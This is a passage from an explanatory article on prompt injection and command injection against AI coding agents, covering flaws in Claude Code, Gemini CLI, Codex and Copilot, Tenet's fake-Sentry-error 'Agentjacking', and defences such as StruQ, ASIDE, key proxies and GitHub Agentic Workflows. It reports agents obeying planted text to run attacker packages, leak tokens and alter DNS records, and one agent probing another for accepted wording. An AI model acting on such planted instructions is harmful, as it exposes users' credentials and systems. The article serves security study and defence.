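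An attacker could do worse than steal a model key. By default, the action authenticates to Anthropic through OpenID Connect and receives a GitHub token with write access to the project's code. The credentials for requesting that authentication were in the job's environment variables, so an attacker who stole them could obtain the GitHub token from another computer. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and passed the change on to projects that use it.

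RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default.

The next day RyotaK reported a second problem, in the example workflow that Anthropic published for people to copy. The example turned on the setting that admits everyone. Anthropic described this setting as risky in its documentation and said to use it only with very limited permissions, such as write access to issues. But a token with that access can also edit other people's issues. An attacker could get the token from the run's public summary, wait for a maintainer to ask Claude for help with an issue, and change the issue before the agent fetched it. The agent would then receive the attacker's words as text from a trusted user, in a job with access to a stronger token.

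Anthropic stopped publishing the summary by default, made the action ignore text edited after the job started, and restricted the arguments the agent could pass to GitHub's command-line program. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $3,800, plus $1,000 for bypassing the early fixes. Attackers had exploited variants of the misconfiguration by the time RyotaK published in June, and RyotaK's timeline lists the Cline compromise as one case. RyotaK still advises against the setting, having reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

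### Two flaws that received numbers

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated development workflow. Two related flaws were already listed in the CVE catalogue, which security scanners use to identify software that needs updating.

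CVE-2026-54316 was a vulnerability in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool normally asks permission before it visits a site, but Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the approval covered every address on the site, including those an attacker controlled. In its advisory, copied in GitLab's database, Anthropic explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so the agent's requests could pass data to an attacker who watched the counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163 and advised people who update manually to install the latest version.

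CVE-2026-12537, which affected Gemini CLI and Google's action, is closer to command injection than to prompt injection. When Gemini CLI ran in an automated job, it treated its working folder as trusted and loaded settings from it, so an outsider whose pull request was in that folder could supply the settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that a malicious settings file could run code on the machine before Gemini CLI's sandbox started.

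Google's advisory of 24 April, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), also covers a fault that did involve the model. When set to approve every tool call automatically, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on shell commands, so a project that allowed only `echo`, which prints text, in effect allowed every command. Google had recommended strict limits for workflows that handle strangers' issues, so maintainers who followed its advice in this mode had much less protection than they thought.

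Version 0.39.1 enforces the limits and no longer trusts folders automatically. Google's action normally installs the latest version, but owners of projects set to use an older one must change that themselves. They must also review each workflow before marking its folder as trusted, and tighten the workflow first if it processes outsiders' text.

### Whether these are product vulnerabilities

For the April findings, Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4. GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used the agent's code to show that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. In late April, VentureBeat reported that none of the three companies had issued a CVE number or published a security advisory for the findings.

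The companies had some reason not to treat these flaws as ordinary vulnerabilities. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions and the one that contains the fix. No version of these agents can be relied on to resist every planted command, so an entry for prompt injection itself might never list a fixed version. Maintainers also choose the triggers, permissions and secrets for their own workflows. Anthropic told Guan that its review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub described the exposed variables as an architectural limitation.

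But the leaks also depended on decisions that only the companies could make. Anthropic had given a code reviewer unrestricted tools and a copy of every variable in the job. GitHub had built a filter that covered one process and missed two others. A company can correct these choices in a new version, but a maintainer who has pinned an action to an older version needs to know that the update matters, and a scanner can't flag the older version without a published entry to match it against.

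Anthropic's later conduct also weakens the case for not publishing an advisory. It published one for CVE-2026-54316, which scored only 6.0 and, like Guan's attack, required an attacker to get planted text in front of the model. The need for prompt injection therefore can't explain why Anthropic published no advisory for the finding it had rated 9.4. It would make more sense to treat a model's tendency to follow planted text as a known limitation, and to publish an advisory whenever the product gives a misled model access it didn't need.

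Meged reported to Anthropic that Claude Code could read files outside its working folder. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the August talk, the company first replied that this was outside its threat model. It issued a fix after Meged showed that the access could expose secrets, and the notes list three rounds of patches over about three months. Google instead redesigned Gemini CLI's rules about what to trust. OpenAI split an affected workflow into separate jobs and made its sandbox read-only.

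The first responses to the April findings were narrower. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that Google had added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged, and that Anthropic had blocked only the command Guan used to list processes. Guan expected the attack on Anthropic's agent to work again with different wording, but had not tried a complete attack on the new version. GitHub said only that it was exploring ways to restrict access to the variables.

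Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use, because someone who blocks dangerous commands one at a time is likely to miss some. Microsoft recommends a stricter test, the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never meet three conditions at once. These resemble Willison's three conditions for a leak but also count the ability to change things. An agent that answers strangers' issues already reads untrusted text and posts replies, so it can't be allowed to reach any secret, including its own model key. The project then has to keep the key in a separate program that makes the agent's model requests, as GitHub's newer agent workflows do.

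## The branch name that Codex's setup code ran as a command

The setup code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would run part of a branch's name as a command, which could steal the user's GitHub token. BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for managing accounts and permissions, described the flaw on 30 March 2026, after its research team, Phantom Labs, found it. Restricting the model's tools would not have prevented the attack, because the command ran before the model started work. The researchers demonstrated the attack, and CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) reports no evidence of real attacks.

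### From the branch name to the token

A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, and the developer who creates it chooses its name. *AI Security*, hasamba's forum summary of the researchers' report, describes what happened when a developer gave Codex a task on the web. The site sent OpenAI the prompt, the branch's name and an identifier for the working environment. OpenAI's servers then started a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and copied the repository into it.

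According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the setup code for this copying step inserted the branch name into a shell command without checking it. A shell splits a line into commands and arguments at characters such as spaces and semicolons, so it can run part of a branch name as a separate command. The container received the GitHub token in plain text during this step, so that command could read it.

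*OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (Apostol, 2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a command in the request to Codex. The command saved the repository's address, which contained the token, to a file. The researchers then asked the agent to read out the file. The attack works only for someone who can already give Codex tasks from the victim's account.

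To target other users, the researchers put a command in the name of a real GitHub branch. GitHub doesn't allow ordinary spaces in branch names, so they used a substitute that the shell accepted. They also added a long run of blank characters so that Codex's interface showed only "main", the usual name for a project's primary branch. When a user ran Codex on the branch, the container sent the user's token to the researchers' server.

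### Who could use it, and what they gained

Daniel Vaughan's *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026) explains that the attacker needed write access to a repository that the victim also used. Far fewer people have such access than could open an issue for Cline's triage agent, but they may include contractors, occasional contributors and anyone who has taken over a contributor's account. The victim then had to run Codex on the attacker's branch. If the attacker could make it the repository's default branch, people would be more likely to select it.

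The Hacker News (2026) reports that the command in the branch's name also ran during code reviews, in the container that started when someone mentioned @codex in a pull request comment. This exposed an installation token, which GitHub issues to an app installed on an account or organisation, rather than to an individual user.

A contributor to one repository could gain far wider access this way. Kinnaird McQuade, BeyondTrust's chief security architect, said an attacker with the user's token could read and change that user's entire codebase. By default, Codex's permissions also covered workflows and, where an organisation had authorised it, private resources. The token soon expired, but an automated attack could steal and use it before then, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. One maliciously named branch in a busy repository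 could also expose several developers' tokens.

The Hacker News lists four affected products: the ChatGPT website and Codex's command-line program, software development kit and code editor extension. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that the last three involved credentials stored on the developer's computer, which the researchers could use to repeat the attack through OpenAI's servers. An attacker would first have had to obtain those credentials. The list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a branch name could run commands on a developer's laptop.

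Codex also has a defence against planted instructions, but it didn't help here. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup code runs first, with network access and any secrets the developer has configured. Codex then removes those secrets and starts the agent, which is offline unless the developer allows internet access. An attacker who misleads the model with a planted instruction therefore has less to steal and fewer ways to send it out. But the branch name ran as a command during setup, when the container had both the GitHub token and internet access.

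### The fixes

The researchers reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI issued a first fix a week later. In hasamba's timeline, a fix for shell commands in GitHub branch names followed on 22 January 2026. On 30 January, OpenAI strengthened its escaping further and limited the access of the GitHub tokens. On 5 February, it rated the flaw critical and gave permission to publish. The Hacker News dates the patch to 5 February, but by hasamba's account the fixes were already in place.

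OpenAI stopped the shell from running the branch name by checking it and escaping its special characters. It also gave tokens fewer permissions and made them expire sooner, which would limit the damage if someone found another way in. Vaughan adds that OpenAI began passing arguments separately instead of pasting them into a line of text, but CSO Online, which Vaughan cites for this, says only that OpenAI hardened the way it constructs commands.

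### Keeping a value out of the code

In the branch-name attack, ordinary software ran the command without any mistake by a model, so training the model to resist planted instructions would not have helped. The flaw was command injection, which programmers have long known how to prevent completely.

Escaping marks special characters so that the shell treats them as ordinary ones. A program can also avoid the shell by starting git directly and passing the branch name as a separate argument, so that a semicolon in the name has no special meaning. The programmer still has to prevent git from reading the name as an option, but git has fixed rules for this.

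Databases offer the same kind of protection. Suppose a bicycle shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its programmer pastes whatever the customer types into the query. A customer called O'Brien would produce this:

```sql
SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien';
```

SQL uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text starts and ends, so the database takes the surname O'Brien to be "O", tries to interpret "Brien" as SQL, and reports an error. A customer who deliberately typed valid SQL after the apostrophe might get the database to run it.

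A parameterised query has a placeholder where the surname would go:

```sql
SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE surname = $1;
```

The website sends this query to the database and supplies "O'Brien" separately as the value of `$1`. The database parses the query without the value, so whatever the customer types can't change what the query does and is only used as the surname to look for. The 2026 paper *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* credits this separation, rather than better recognition of hostile queries, with solving SQL injection.

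Programmers have to apply the remedy everywhere that outside text reaches a command. Two weeks before the branch-name report, Mill and Vanunu's *CVE-2025-61260* (2025) described a separate command injection in Codex's command-line program, through a project's configuration. In September 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another flaw, in how Codex handled arguments to git commands. An attacker could use it to run code if the user opened a malicious folder. Finding every place that needs the remedy is tedious, but an attacker can't get past a proper fix by rewording the text.

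### Why a prompt has no placeholder

Suppose someone gives a branch a name that asks the agent, in plain English with hyphens between the words, to copy its token into a pull request. The corrected setup code handles this safely because git receives the whole request as a name. But the agent may later list the branches, which makes the name part of the model's input. Escaping doesn't help there, because the request contains no special shell characters to escape and its ordinary words might influence the model.

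Applications can send a model its instructions and data in separate fields, much like a parameterised query. But the model still receives the fields as one sequence, and the markers between them lack the fixed rules that a database's parser applies to a placeholder. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when its marker gives a different source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends labels and warnings as good engineering practice, but concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

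### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

On 8 December 2025, eight days before OpenAI received the branch-name report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's argument that language models do not distinguish instructions from data. In SQL, David C writes, an instruction is something the database engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so detecting attacks, training models to prefer instructions over data, and marking the data are all attempts to add the distinction.

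David C says only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. Developers should limit what a misled model can do. They should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

David C worries about the comparison with SQL partly because SQL injection remained a problem for so long. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies now adding models to most of their applications could repeat this, and they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt afterwards.

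The fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't by itself prove that it can't separate instructions from data. A processor also handles both as numbers in the same memory, and engineers later added hardware that stops data from running as code. Researchers have tried, with partial success, to build models that similarly treat marked text differently.

### Trying to build the boundary into the model

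Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, treat prompt injection as another case of control and data sharing a channel. Their oldest example is the telephone network, which once used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a control signal. Callers could get free calls by playing the tone into the handset, until engineers separated the channels. Chen and colleagues propose the same separation for models, with one input for the developer's prompt and another for data.

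In StruQ, a program puts a reserved separator between the instructions and the data, and removes any copies of it from the data. Like escaping, this guarantees that an attacker can't forge the separator. But the model still receives both as one sequence, so the researchers also trained it to ignore instructions after the separator. Attacks written by hand then succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. An automated attack that searches for effective wording still succeeded 58 percent of the time on a Llama model, down from 97 percent. Chen and colleagues call the system "not yet fully secure".

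Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, went further by changing the model itself. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and normally uses the same vector wherever the token appears. If *E*(*x*) is the vector for token *x*, and *R* is a fixed rotation, ASIDE uses:

Instruction: *E*(*x*)  
Data: *R E*(*x*)

The word "delete" therefore has one vector in the developer's prompt and another in a customer's ticket. The application decides which to use, so nothing written in the ticket can change the label. Across several small models, the average attack success rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on one test and from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on another. The researchers deliberately left attack examples out of the training, so a model trained on them might do better. But many attacks still succeeded even though the model had a reliable label for the data.

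Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue mathematically that some weakness must remain. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

Error = ½ × (1 − *D*)

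Here *D* measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. With *D* at 0.9, even the best possible method would be wrong 5 percent of the time. In an ordinary model the sets overlap at the start, because the same word has the same vector in both. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the sets also overlap at later stages of processing.

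The paper concludes that perfect prevention is impossible in such models, which is stronger than its argument supports. It requires a model's decisions about tools to stay the same whenever someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee this for every possible rewording, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. The paper also doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed.

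Pant and colleagues exclude designs that keep untrusted text away from the model's decisions, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text or, as in CaMeL, a program outside the model that authorises its tool calls. Structured prompts without such a program can make attacks rarer, but they haven't supplied the boundary that a parameterised query provides, so David C's warning holds for agents that rely on the model alone. For Codex, escaping protects the setup code from a hostile branch name, and a token with fewer permissions and a shorter life also limits the damage when the model follows instructions in the name.

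## The false error report that ran on developers' machines

OpenAI could weaken the token in Codex's containers because it ran those containers itself. An agent on a developer's own computer usually runs under the developer's account and can access any keys stored there. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that secures AI agents, showed that a stranger could get such an agent to run a program by filing a false error report with Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. The researchers' demonstration reached agents at real organisations, unlike the attacks on Supabase's and GitHub's servers, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*.

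### A key that anyone can copy

When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the site's owner cannot see it. Sites that use Sentry therefore include a small program that reports the error. To tell this program where to send its reports, Sentry gives each project a Data Source Name (DSN), a line of text containing a server address, a project number and a public key. The browser needs the DSN, so any visitor can copy it from the page's source code.

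Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says a DSN is safe to publish because it only lets people submit new events, not read existing ones. DSNs used to include a secret part, which Sentry has effectively abandoned. In the forum thread *DSN private/public*, someone replying for Sentry explained that nobody can hide a DSN in a browser's JavaScript, so the company doesn't call it a secret. Another participant thought owners should still make some effort to keep DSNs private where they can. Sentry recommends separate DSNs for a site's browser code and server code, and the server's DSN never has to appear on a web page.

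Public keys were a small risk when only people read the errors, since a prankster could do little more than waste an engineer's time. Sentry acknowledges that anyone can use a DSN to send whatever information they want, but says this rarely happens. It lets owners block IP addresses and replace a DSN, but neither helps much against a planted command, because the attacker needs to get only one event through and a website has to publish its new DSN too.

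### From the error to the command

The attacker sends Sentry one event and can choose almost everything in it, including the error message, tags and technical details. Nothing more happens until a developer asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved errors. The agent then requests those errors through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the false error along with the real ones.

Tenet's researchers wrote their event in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and blocks of code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they put Markdown text in the error's message and in the names of some other fields. When the server passed the event to the agent, the planted text looked exactly like Sentry's own formatting. Its "Resolution" section recommended running a command that downloaded a package from npm's public registry and immediately ran it.

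The agent ran the command in a shell, not through Sentry's server. According to Sentry's setup instructions, the server has read-only access to a customer's data by default. That setting protects the error records, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do in the shell. Someone who reviewed the server and the shell separately could easily have missed the danger of combining them.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the package even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that the agents always obeyed, which contradicts the 85 percent success rate in its next paragraph.

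The attack, which Tenet named Agentjacking and called a new class of attack, is ordinary indirect prompt injection, and the weakness was already known. In March 2026 the security company Snyk (2026) ran an automated audit of an add-on that connects agents to Sentry. The audit flagged a medium risk that the text of Sentry issues could carry instructions to the agent. Tenet's more important contribution was to test whether agents in everyday use would act on such instructions.

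### Everything the developer can open

An operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the person who started it. A coding agent started from a developer's terminal can therefore open any file the developer can, unless the agent has its own restrictions. The agent may need only one project's folder, but the developer's account often holds credentials for every project they work on. The runner in Cline's triage job, by comparison, held a limited GitHub token and a key for Anthropic's models.

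Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists what an attacker could get this way. Environment variables might contain AWS keys and tokens for GitHub and Sentry. The attacker could also get saved git credentials, private repository addresses and the developer's identity. Hackread adds SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. Another likely target is the configuration file for Docker, a tool for packaging software. That file may contain logins for the registries where a company stores its packages.

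Tenet reportedly collected much less than this. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* describes a package that looked for sensitive environment variables, checked the sizes of the AWS and Docker configuration files, and examined the computer's network connections. It sent Tenet's server a summary labelled as a security scan for responsible disclosure. A file's size suggests that the file contains something but doesn't reveal what, so the test couldn't show whether any key still worked or what it gave access to. But the package ran with the developer's full permissions, so an attacker's package could have sent the files themselves.

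### Whose agents, and how many

Tenet inspected websites' code, searched GitHub and Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found 2,388 organisations with a DSN that would accept false errors. HEAL Security reports that only 71 of them, about 3 percent, appeared in a ranking of the million most popular sites, so many of the others probably had little web traffic. Tenet counted organisations whether or not anyone there had connected an agent to Sentry, so an attacker could have hijacked agents at only some of them.

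The number of successful attacks is less clear. Tenet wrote that more than 100 agents acted on the injected errors. HEAL Security describes more than 100 confirmed executions, at organisations that included a large cloud company, a hosting provider, start-ups and individual developers. Hackread counts more than 100 organisations, among them a technology company worth about $250 billion. The number of organisations could be much smaller than the number of agents, because one company with thirty developers might account for thirty agents.

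Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that Tenet had an 85 percent success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. None of these reports gives the number of attempts. If the 100 or so executions were the successes, Tenet made about 118 attempts, but if 100 was the number of attempts, about 85 succeeded. The combined rate also doesn't show whether success varied by agent or by the model each agent used.

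The 85 percent success rate probably comes from trials in which the researchers could watch the agent. The Hacker News attributes it to controlled tests against more than 100 organisations, but a rate would be hard to measure that way. Tenet's server received a message only when an agent ran the package, so Tenet could not tell whether an agent had refused or no developer had asked one about the error. The rate estimates how often an agent runs the package once it reads the planted error, and an attacker who sent the same error to all 2,388 organisations should expect a much lower success rate.

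Tenet says the developers only asked their agents to investigate errors. Some of the tests ran in automated cloud jobs, where nobody is present to approve a command. On developers' own computers, an agent may have had permission to run commands without asking, or its user may have approved one out of habit. The press reports don't separate these cases, although the difference matters to an owner deciding whether to rely on approval prompts.

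Hackread and HEAL Security also don't say whether the organisations had agreed to the tests. Tenet's label on its traffic suggests that it expected some of them to be surprised. Testing organisations without their knowledge gives more realistic results, because nobody changes their settings beforehand, but it also means running code on other people's computers without permission. Khan avoided this problem by testing Cline's workflow on a copy. Hackread says the tests ended on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published its main figures, but doesn't explain what the last week added.

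CPO Magazine reported that it was unclear whether any real attacker had used the technique.

### What Sentry could and could not fix

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. The news site Forkast reports that Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". HEAL Security explains that Sentry meant it was not defensible at the point where Sentry receives errors, and that Sentry recommended using software on the model's side instead.

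Sentry added a filter for all its customers, but it blocks only one specific string. According to Hackread, that string came from Tenet's own test. A reworded attack would get past the filter, and a model can do the rewording. In a laboratory test that SecurityWeek describes, Tenet had one AI agent attack another. Each time the target refused, its answer revealed wording it would accept, and eventually it ran the attack.

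Sentry is right that it can't reliably block false error reports as they arrive. Genuine reports come from the browsers of unknown visitors, and an attacker can copy anything in the page that might identify a report as genuine. Sentry also can't reject every report that contains a command, because real error messages often quote code. Even a perfect test for false reports could let malicious commands through, because a genuine report can include text that a stranger typed into a form.

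But Sentry also makes the MCP server, and its position is less convincing there. The planted text looked like Sentry's advice because the server didn't keep the error's formatting separate from its own. Sentry could escape the Markdown or return the customer's error data in clearly marked fields. A model might still follow the command, as the experiments with StruQ and ASIDE suggest, but it would be harder for the attacker to pass it off as Sentry's advice. Supabase at least labelled its query results as untrusted.

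Such labels would not stop an attack that Tenet reported to Sentry in June and presented in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read a false error and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the code. Coding agents can request Seer's analysis and recommended fixes through the MCP server, a feature that Sentry promotes in its documentation. The command reaches the coding agent in text that Seer wrote, so marking the original error as untrusted doesn't help. Only Sentry can change how Seer uses the errors it reads.

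### The agent's maker and its user

Fixing Sentry would still leave other services open to the same attack. Tenet found more than 2,700 public keys that an attacker could use to file false alerts in Datadog, a monitoring service. The attacker doesn't need a key for Cloudflare, which protects websites from hostile traffic. Its firewall records blocked requests word for word, so an attacker can plant text by sending a request that the firewall will block. When someone asked an agent to review the blocked requests, it followed the planted text and changed the records that direct the company's web traffic and email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the setup that Cloudflare recommends.

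A good reason to put more responsibility on the makers of agents is that otherwise each service that supplies data would have to make every stranger's text harmless to every model. Tenet blames a limitation of the models, which the makers can't promise to remove. But the makers also write the program around the model, which controls whether a command needs approval, which files the agent can open and which sites it can contact. They can fix these controls in one place for all their users, whatever service the planted text comes from.

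Developers can act sooner by blocking outgoing network traffic by default, requiring a person to approve every command, and treating any token the agent can reach as at risk, as Tenet advised in August. Tenet also advised never letting data become an instruction, which is a good aim but not something developers can configure. It released Agent-JackStop, a free set of protections for Cursor and Claude Code, which CPO Magazine says reduces the risk.

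Tenet says that blocking outgoing traffic would by itself stop both the download and the leak, so the claim in the title of its June post that "nothing catches" the attack seems exaggerated. The block is inconvenient, though, because developers often need npm to install packages. If they make an exception for npm, the agent can download the attacker's package again. The package still couldn't send anything to the attacker's own server, but it might leak data through a site on the approved list.

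A more dependable step is to run the agent under a separate account, or in a container that has only the project's files and a few limited credentials. CPO Magazine reports that sandboxes didn't stop agents from acting on the planted instructions. A sandbox can still limit the damage if the developer's keys are outside it, because the attacker's program would have little to steal. The developer then has to decide which credentials each task needs. Most people will probably isolate their agents this way only if the agent's maker sets it up for them, so agent makers bear the most responsibility, followed closely by Sentry, which makes the MCP server.

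### Copilot CLI and the meaning of a vulnerability

A similar disagreement arose in October 2026 over Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line. The security company Adversa reported that the agent leaked a file of secrets from the machine after reading a web page. The attack's success varied by model, and GitHub declined to call it a vulnerability.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had made the same decision a year earlier about a different attack. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, reported that instructions in a file's name could influence Copilot Chat. Microsoft replied on 3 October 2025 that this was consistent with the intended design of workspace trust, a feature of the VS Code editor that asks users whether they trust a folder before enabling everything its files can do. On this view, users accept the risk when they say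 they trust the folder. This argument is fair for a folder, because users can inspect it first or decline to trust it. It would be much weaker for a web page or an error report that the agent fetches during a task, because the user may never have seen the text.

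## GitHub Agentic Workflows and agents that hold no secrets

A developer who isolates an agent still has to decide which credentials to give it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview on 11 June, is designed so that the agent gets none. It runs agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Copilot inside GitHub Actions to sort issues, investigate failed builds and update documentation.

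In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program on the runner can read the same environment variables and configuration files, which is how the review agents could post their own keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company designed Agentic Workflows assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to send data out.

### From an issue to a comment

Suppose a stranger reports a broken login page to a project that uses an agent to answer new issues. The project's owner has written the workflow as a Markdown file of settings and ordinary English instructions, which a compiler turns into a normal GitHub Actions workflow. By default, the compiler runs in strict mode and rejects the file if it gives the agent's job write permission.

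According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the workflow's first job checks whether the person who triggered it has a role that the owner allows. The second job disables mentions of other users in the issue's text, removes links to unapproved sites and converts HTML tags to plain brackets. This conversion keeps the words of hidden comments, so the model still receives any instructions in them.

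The agent runs in the third job, where it can read the repository but not change it. It looks up code and other issues through GitHub's MCP server. To answer the stranger, it calls a tool that adds a proposed comment to a file instead of posting it. In simplified form, the proposal might look like this:

```json
{"type": "add_comment", "issue": 214, "body": "Which browser are you using?"}
```

When the agent finishes, a program searches its output for the workflow's secrets and masks any it finds. A fourth job then uses a second model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of the project's policies. This model can't change the repository either. Ordinary software also checks that the owner allowed this kind of change and that the agent hasn't exceeded the owner's limit, such as three pull requests per run. If the proposal passes, a final job posts the comment, using a token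 that can write to issues but not to code.

The second model is the least dependable of these checks. It uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads output that an attacker may have influenced, so wording that misled the agent could mislead it too. The search for secrets only finds exact matches, so it would miss an encoded key like the one Copilot's agent posted in the April demonstration. The limits on the kind and number of changes are stronger because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

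This design would have made the attack on Cline much harder. A planted title might still have led the agent to install a package, if the owner had approved npm's site, but the attacker's code would have run in a container without a model key or a GitHub token. The owner would still have to check the build cache, because the agent's job can restore and save one. A release job should never use files that a misled agent has saved.

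### One request through a proxy

The agent needs its model to work, and the company that runs the model accepts only requests with a valid key. GitHub therefore puts a proxy between the agent and the model. This program, also called a credential broker, receives the agent's requests, adds the key and passes them on.

OpenAI's Codex action for GitHub uses a similar proxy, described in *codex-responses-api-proxy*. Suppose Codex is reviewing a pull request. It sends a request like this to the proxy, which runs on the same machine:

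```http
POST /v1/responses
Host: 127.0.0.1:60001

{"input": "Review this change: ..."}
```

The proxy then sends OpenAI the same request with the key added:

```http
POST /v1/responses
Host: api.openai.com
Authorization: Bearer <the project's OpenAI key>

{"input": "Review this change: ..."}
```

OpenAI's answer comes back through the proxy, so the agent never needs the key and can't include it in a review. The proxy forwards only this type of request and would block an attempt to use another OpenAI service, such as file storage.

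But the proxy doesn't assess the text inside a request. If the agent follows an instruction in the pull request's title to answer a long list of questions about Bitcoin mining, its requests will have the same address and form as the request above. The proxy will add the key and forward them, and the project will pay for the answers. OpenAI's *Security* warns of this kind of abuse in projects that let anyone start the agent. A proxy could also limit spending, but the options listed for OpenAI's proxy don't include such a limit.

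Both proxies substitute the owner's key for any key the agent supplies. This helps against the trick PromptArmor used on Claude Cowork, in which planted text made the agent upload files to Anthropic's service with the attacker's key. With the owner's key, the files would go to the owner's account.

The protection works only if the agent can't bypass the proxy. The sample command in *API proxy sidecar*, part of the documentation for GitHub's firewall, puts the model companies' addresses on the list of approved sites. An owner who copies the command should check whether the agent can also contact those companies directly.

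### Keeping the agent away from the proxy's memory

GitHub runs its proxy in a separate container, so the agent can't read the proxy's memory unless the agent escapes its own container. Another container holds the credentials for MCP servers. But GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish between the agent and other code in the agent's container. A malicious package that the agent installs could therefore send requests to the model at the owner's expense.

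OpenAI's proxy runs on the same machine as Codex and depends on the operating system to keep them apart. GitHub's runners normally let a program use `sudo`, a command for acting as administrator, without a password. An administrator can read other programs' memory through special system files. An agent with `sudo` could therefore read the key from the proxy's memory even if it couldn't change files or use the network. OpenAI says this surprises many developers.

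By default, the Codex action removes access to `sudo` before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, later steps in the job can't use `sudo` either. Owners can instead run the agent under a separate account with few permissions. On Windows runners, the action works only in a mode that OpenAI calls "unsafe".

Hiding the key also doesn't make the machine safe to reuse, because a misled agent might leave a program running or alter a script that a later step runs with more permissions. OpenAI therefore recommends running Codex as the last step in its job and passing its answer to a new job on a fresh machine.

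OpenAI's sample workflows differ in how carefully they apply this separation. The sample in the README, also titled *Codex GitHub Action*, gives the agent's job read-only permission and lets only the second job post comments. The sample in the developer guide also uses a second job for posting, but it gives the agent's job permission to write to pull requests. The README's version is better because the agent doesn't need that permission.

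### Approved sites

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent's web traffic must pass through a firewall that blocks every site not on the workflow's list. The owner can approve individual addresses and groups of sites, such as those that supply Python or JavaScript packages. Strict mode doesn't allow wildcards, which could approve every address under a domain.

Such a list limits where the agent can send data, but not what it does on an approved site. If an owner approves a site where anyone can open an account, planted text could include a token for the attacker's account and have the agent upload data to it. The proxy wouldn't prevent this because it handles only requests to the model.

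Codex's default sandbox blocks all network access. This is safer, but the owner has to install any packages the agent needs before it starts. This suits a review better than a task where the agent finds halfway through that it needs another library.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

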